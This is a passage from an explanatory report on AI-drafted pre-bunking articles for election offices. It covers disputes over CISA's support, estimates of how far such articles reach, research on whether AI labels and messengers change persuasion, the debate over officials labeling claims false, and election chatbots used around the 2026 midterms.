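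The government doesn't seem to have answered Lewandowsky directly, but it has defended its record on election security. Charles Abernathy, CISA's acting director of legislative affairs, wrote in a letter to Congress that election offices would have the same support as other critical infrastructure. In a 13-page election security plan published in September 2026, CISA wrote that the Department of Homeland Security has "consistently supported" such services. Swenson (2026) reported in *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to implement the plan in full.

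State officials disagree about how much support they received. Several told the Associated Press that CISA's security tests and live training exercises were unavailable before the midterms. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, said some help had continued throughout, including free security reviews of the state's websites.

But these replies are about cybersecurity, while Lewandowsky's objection is about whether federal officials will tell the truth about fraud. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that many election officials no longer trust the federal government and wouldn't accept its help even if Congress restored the money. An office that uses an AI article writer should therefore check federal claims against state records before giving them to the model.

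### Drafting, approval and publication

Once an election office has the facts, the model can draft an article almost immediately. Approval time is harder to predict, because the researchers had no county board or lawyer to satisfy and did not measure how long an office would take. Skipping approval would be risky, since chatbots make errors about voting rules. An office could save time by approving articles on recurring topics, such as slow counts and placeholder birth dates, before the campaign starts. When a rumor appeared, staff would then only have to check the new details.

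CISA's *Rumor Control Page Start-Up Guide* (2023) encourages state and local officials to set up their own rumor pages, using the federal page as a model. These pages are cheap and give journalists something to quote, but voters have to look for them.

### Getting voters to read it

Even a prompt, accurate correction can reach far fewer people than the rumor. During the 2024 campaign, one fake video received hundreds of thousands of retweets. Corrections from the local board of elections and the county Republican Party received orders of magnitude fewer, according to Lawfare.

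A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a county has 100,000 voters, and an office's advertisement reaches half of them. In the Instagram field study, 12% of the users the video reached watched at least half of it. If 12% of the voters reached by the advertisement read the article:

100,000 × 0.5 × 0.12 = 6,000 readers

In the August 2024 experiment, pre-bunking reduced the share of voters leaning toward the rumor by 5.5 percentage points immediately after the reading. The same effect here would be:

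6,000 × 0.055 = 330 voters

That is a third of 1% of the county's voters, and only if every reader comes across the rumor right after reading the article. The 12% is probably also too high, because an article takes longer than a 19-second video. Doubling the number of readers would help as much as doubling the article's effect, and is probably easier.

An article may help more voters if it reaches local reporters, party officials or poll workers. They can repeat its facts to many people, including some who would never open a link from an election office. No experiment with the AI-written articles has tested this.

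Voters who choose to read an article may also respond differently from the people in the experiment. In their second experiment, Linegar and colleagues found stronger effects when they left out people who barely engaged, such as those who spent less than five seconds on the article's pages. But people who engage may be easier to persuade, and a voter who already distrusts the election office is probably among the least likely to click on an article.

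Nathan Walter, a communications scholar at Northwestern University, told Scientific American that he doubts reading one message can offset the misinformation people regularly see on social media and cable television. The fading effects in the August experiment support his view.

Linegar told Caltech that the team is exploring social media posts and short videos. These could reach people who won't read an article, but a post has little room for the facts that seem to produce most of the effect.

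### Does it matter who sends the message?

Voters in the August experiment read the article as part of a survey. In an election, they would see who had sent it, and opponents could attack the sender. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports how much such an attack might reduce persuasion. In its experiment, people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, for example about rent control. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

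The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from the opposing party. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, and the researchers estimate that the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Participants who had read it wrote more and argued more.

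If an attack on an election office's AI did the same damage, the articles' immediate effect of 0.55 points would shrink to about 0.40. The loss could be larger, because views on election fraud are more closely tied to party than views on rent control. However, most of the persuasive effect remained even after the strongest warning.

An AI label can also reduce persuasion without any attack. Ballot and colleagues had people discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was a person, such as a journalist. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases, but confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 with the AI label and about 13 with the human label. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which seemed to explain much of the difference. Boissin and colleagues had found no such difference in an earlier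 experiment on conspiracy theories in general, so the label's effect may depend on the topic or on how people's opinions of AI have changed.

An election office shouldn't pass off a chatbot as a person. But an official who has checked an AI-drafted article can honestly sign it and take responsibility for it, which might restore some of the lost trust. Nobody has tested whether it would with the pre-bunking articles.

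Evidence that the tool is accurate may also help. Amaddio and colleagues showed people a false claim about gun ownership and crime in Kentucky, followed by a correction from an automated fact-checker. People's existing views on gun control strongly influenced whether they still believed the claim when the researchers described the fact-checker as 67% accurate, but mattered less when they described it as 97% accurate. An office would need to measure its own tool's accuracy before advertising such a figure.

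Less is known about which human messengers work best for election claims. In *Who are Effective and Trustworthy Messengers for Election-Related Communications?*, Sherlock, Hopkins and Moore paired messages with invented Twitter accounts, including a local election official, a pastor, a celebrity author, a fact-checker and a community nonprofit. They had planned a larger sample, but the 2022 election ended the study with 618 participants. That left about 50 people for each of the 12 versions of the messenger, too few to rank the messengers reliably.

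The best evidence comes from Carey and colleagues, whose articles about Republicans affirming Joe Biden's victory worked, though the effects mostly didn't last long. An election office could combine that approach with pre-bunking by asking a respected local Republican to explain, for example, how officials maintain the voter rolls.

### Who decides what is false?

Someone has to decide that a claim is false before anyone can pre-bunk it, and Americans disagree about whether the government should do that. In 2020, election officials flagged false posts and CISA passed them on to social media companies, but it had stopped by 2024 after a lawsuit, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. The Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee accused CISA of using an outside research partnership to "launder its censorship activities" and get around the First Amendment, according to The Federalist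 (2024), a conservative magazine. CISA's defenders say it never tried to coerce the companies.

Pre-bunking doesn't require anyone to remove a post, so the censorship charge doesn't apply to it directly. The critics' best argument against official pre-bunking is that election officials who label a claim false are often judging an accusation against themselves or their colleagues. Broad categories make this conflict of interest worse. The Federalist objected to a chart that listed "delegitimization of election results" as a type of misinformation, and an official could easily stretch that label to cover fair criticism.

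Critics also worry that such work expands once it begins. Fox News quotes Jen Easterly, CISA's director under Biden, as saying in 2021 that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure." An agency that sees its job this way could find a reason to comment on almost any political belief.

The August experiment gives the critics some support, because the researchers labeled a mostly accurate Breitbart article about hacking as misinformation. An election office that did the same could discredit a legitimate concern, and AI would let it do so faster and more often.

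The strongest argument for official pre-bunking is that election officials hold records that can settle many election claims. Officials know how many ballots a county received and whether a hand recount matched the machine count. Krebs contradicted the president in 2020, and the failure of dozens of court challenges supported Krebs. If officials stay silent for fear of being accused of bias, voters may hear only the rumor. A published refutation also leaves everyone free to read the original claim and disagree.

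This argument is convincing for specific claims that outsiders can check, such as whether a county counted more ballots than it had voters, but much weaker for general judgments, such as whether a voting system is secure enough. An office should therefore state exactly which claim it is rejecting, link to the evidence and admit what remains uncertain. Having officials from both parties approve each article would also make it harder for either party to use the system for its own ends.

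Lewandowsky and the House Republicans have opposite politics, but both give voters a reason not to rely on a federal agency's word alone. Using AI to write the articles would make this problem worse, because the AI relies on whatever facts an agency supplies.

Wording can ease tension a little. Wesley Wilcox, the elections supervisor in Marion County, Florida, has stopped using the word "misinformation," Bond reported. Other election offices could do the same without losing much, since Carey and colleagues found that plain facts alone worked at least as well as facts with a warning about misleading tactics.

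### Did anyone use it in the 2026 midterms?

There is no public evidence that an election office used AI-written pre-bunking in the November 2026 midterms. But an office could have done so without announcing it, using either an ordinary chatbot or the team's article writer, which was available online.

Before the midterms, R. Michael Alvarez told Caltech that such tools would be particularly helpful against attempts to undermine confidence in those elections. The team is also working with state officials on chatbots that answer voters' questions using their state's laws and procedures. In its announcement, Caltech does not name the states or report that voters have used the chatbots.

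Arizona expanded an election chatbot before the midterms, but it wasn't a pre-bunking tool. StateScoop's *Arizona secretary of state expands AI chatbot ahead of midterm elections* reports that users of the state's BallotBot choose from preset topics, such as registration deadlines and ballot tracking, and can't type their own questions. Anyone who wants something else gets a phone number and an email address. This prevents the chatbot from generating a false answer, but it also means voters can't ask about a new rumor.

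Researchers at the University of Maryland have come closer with a chatbot that answers voters' questions, including doubts about fraud, from the websites of the state and Montgomery County election boards. Their paper, *VIOLETS*, describes software that divides the official pages into short passages and finds the seven most relevant to a voter's question. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer from those passages. A filter removes links to unapproved websites, and questions that the passages can't answer go to a person for review.

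The researchers planned a randomized trial with Montgomery County residents during the midterms to compare the chatbot with a search of official election information and with unrelated questions. They will measure belief in election conspiracy theories and confidence in the vote count, but have not yet posted results. The comparison with search could show whether voters need an AI or only a good way to find what their election office has already published.
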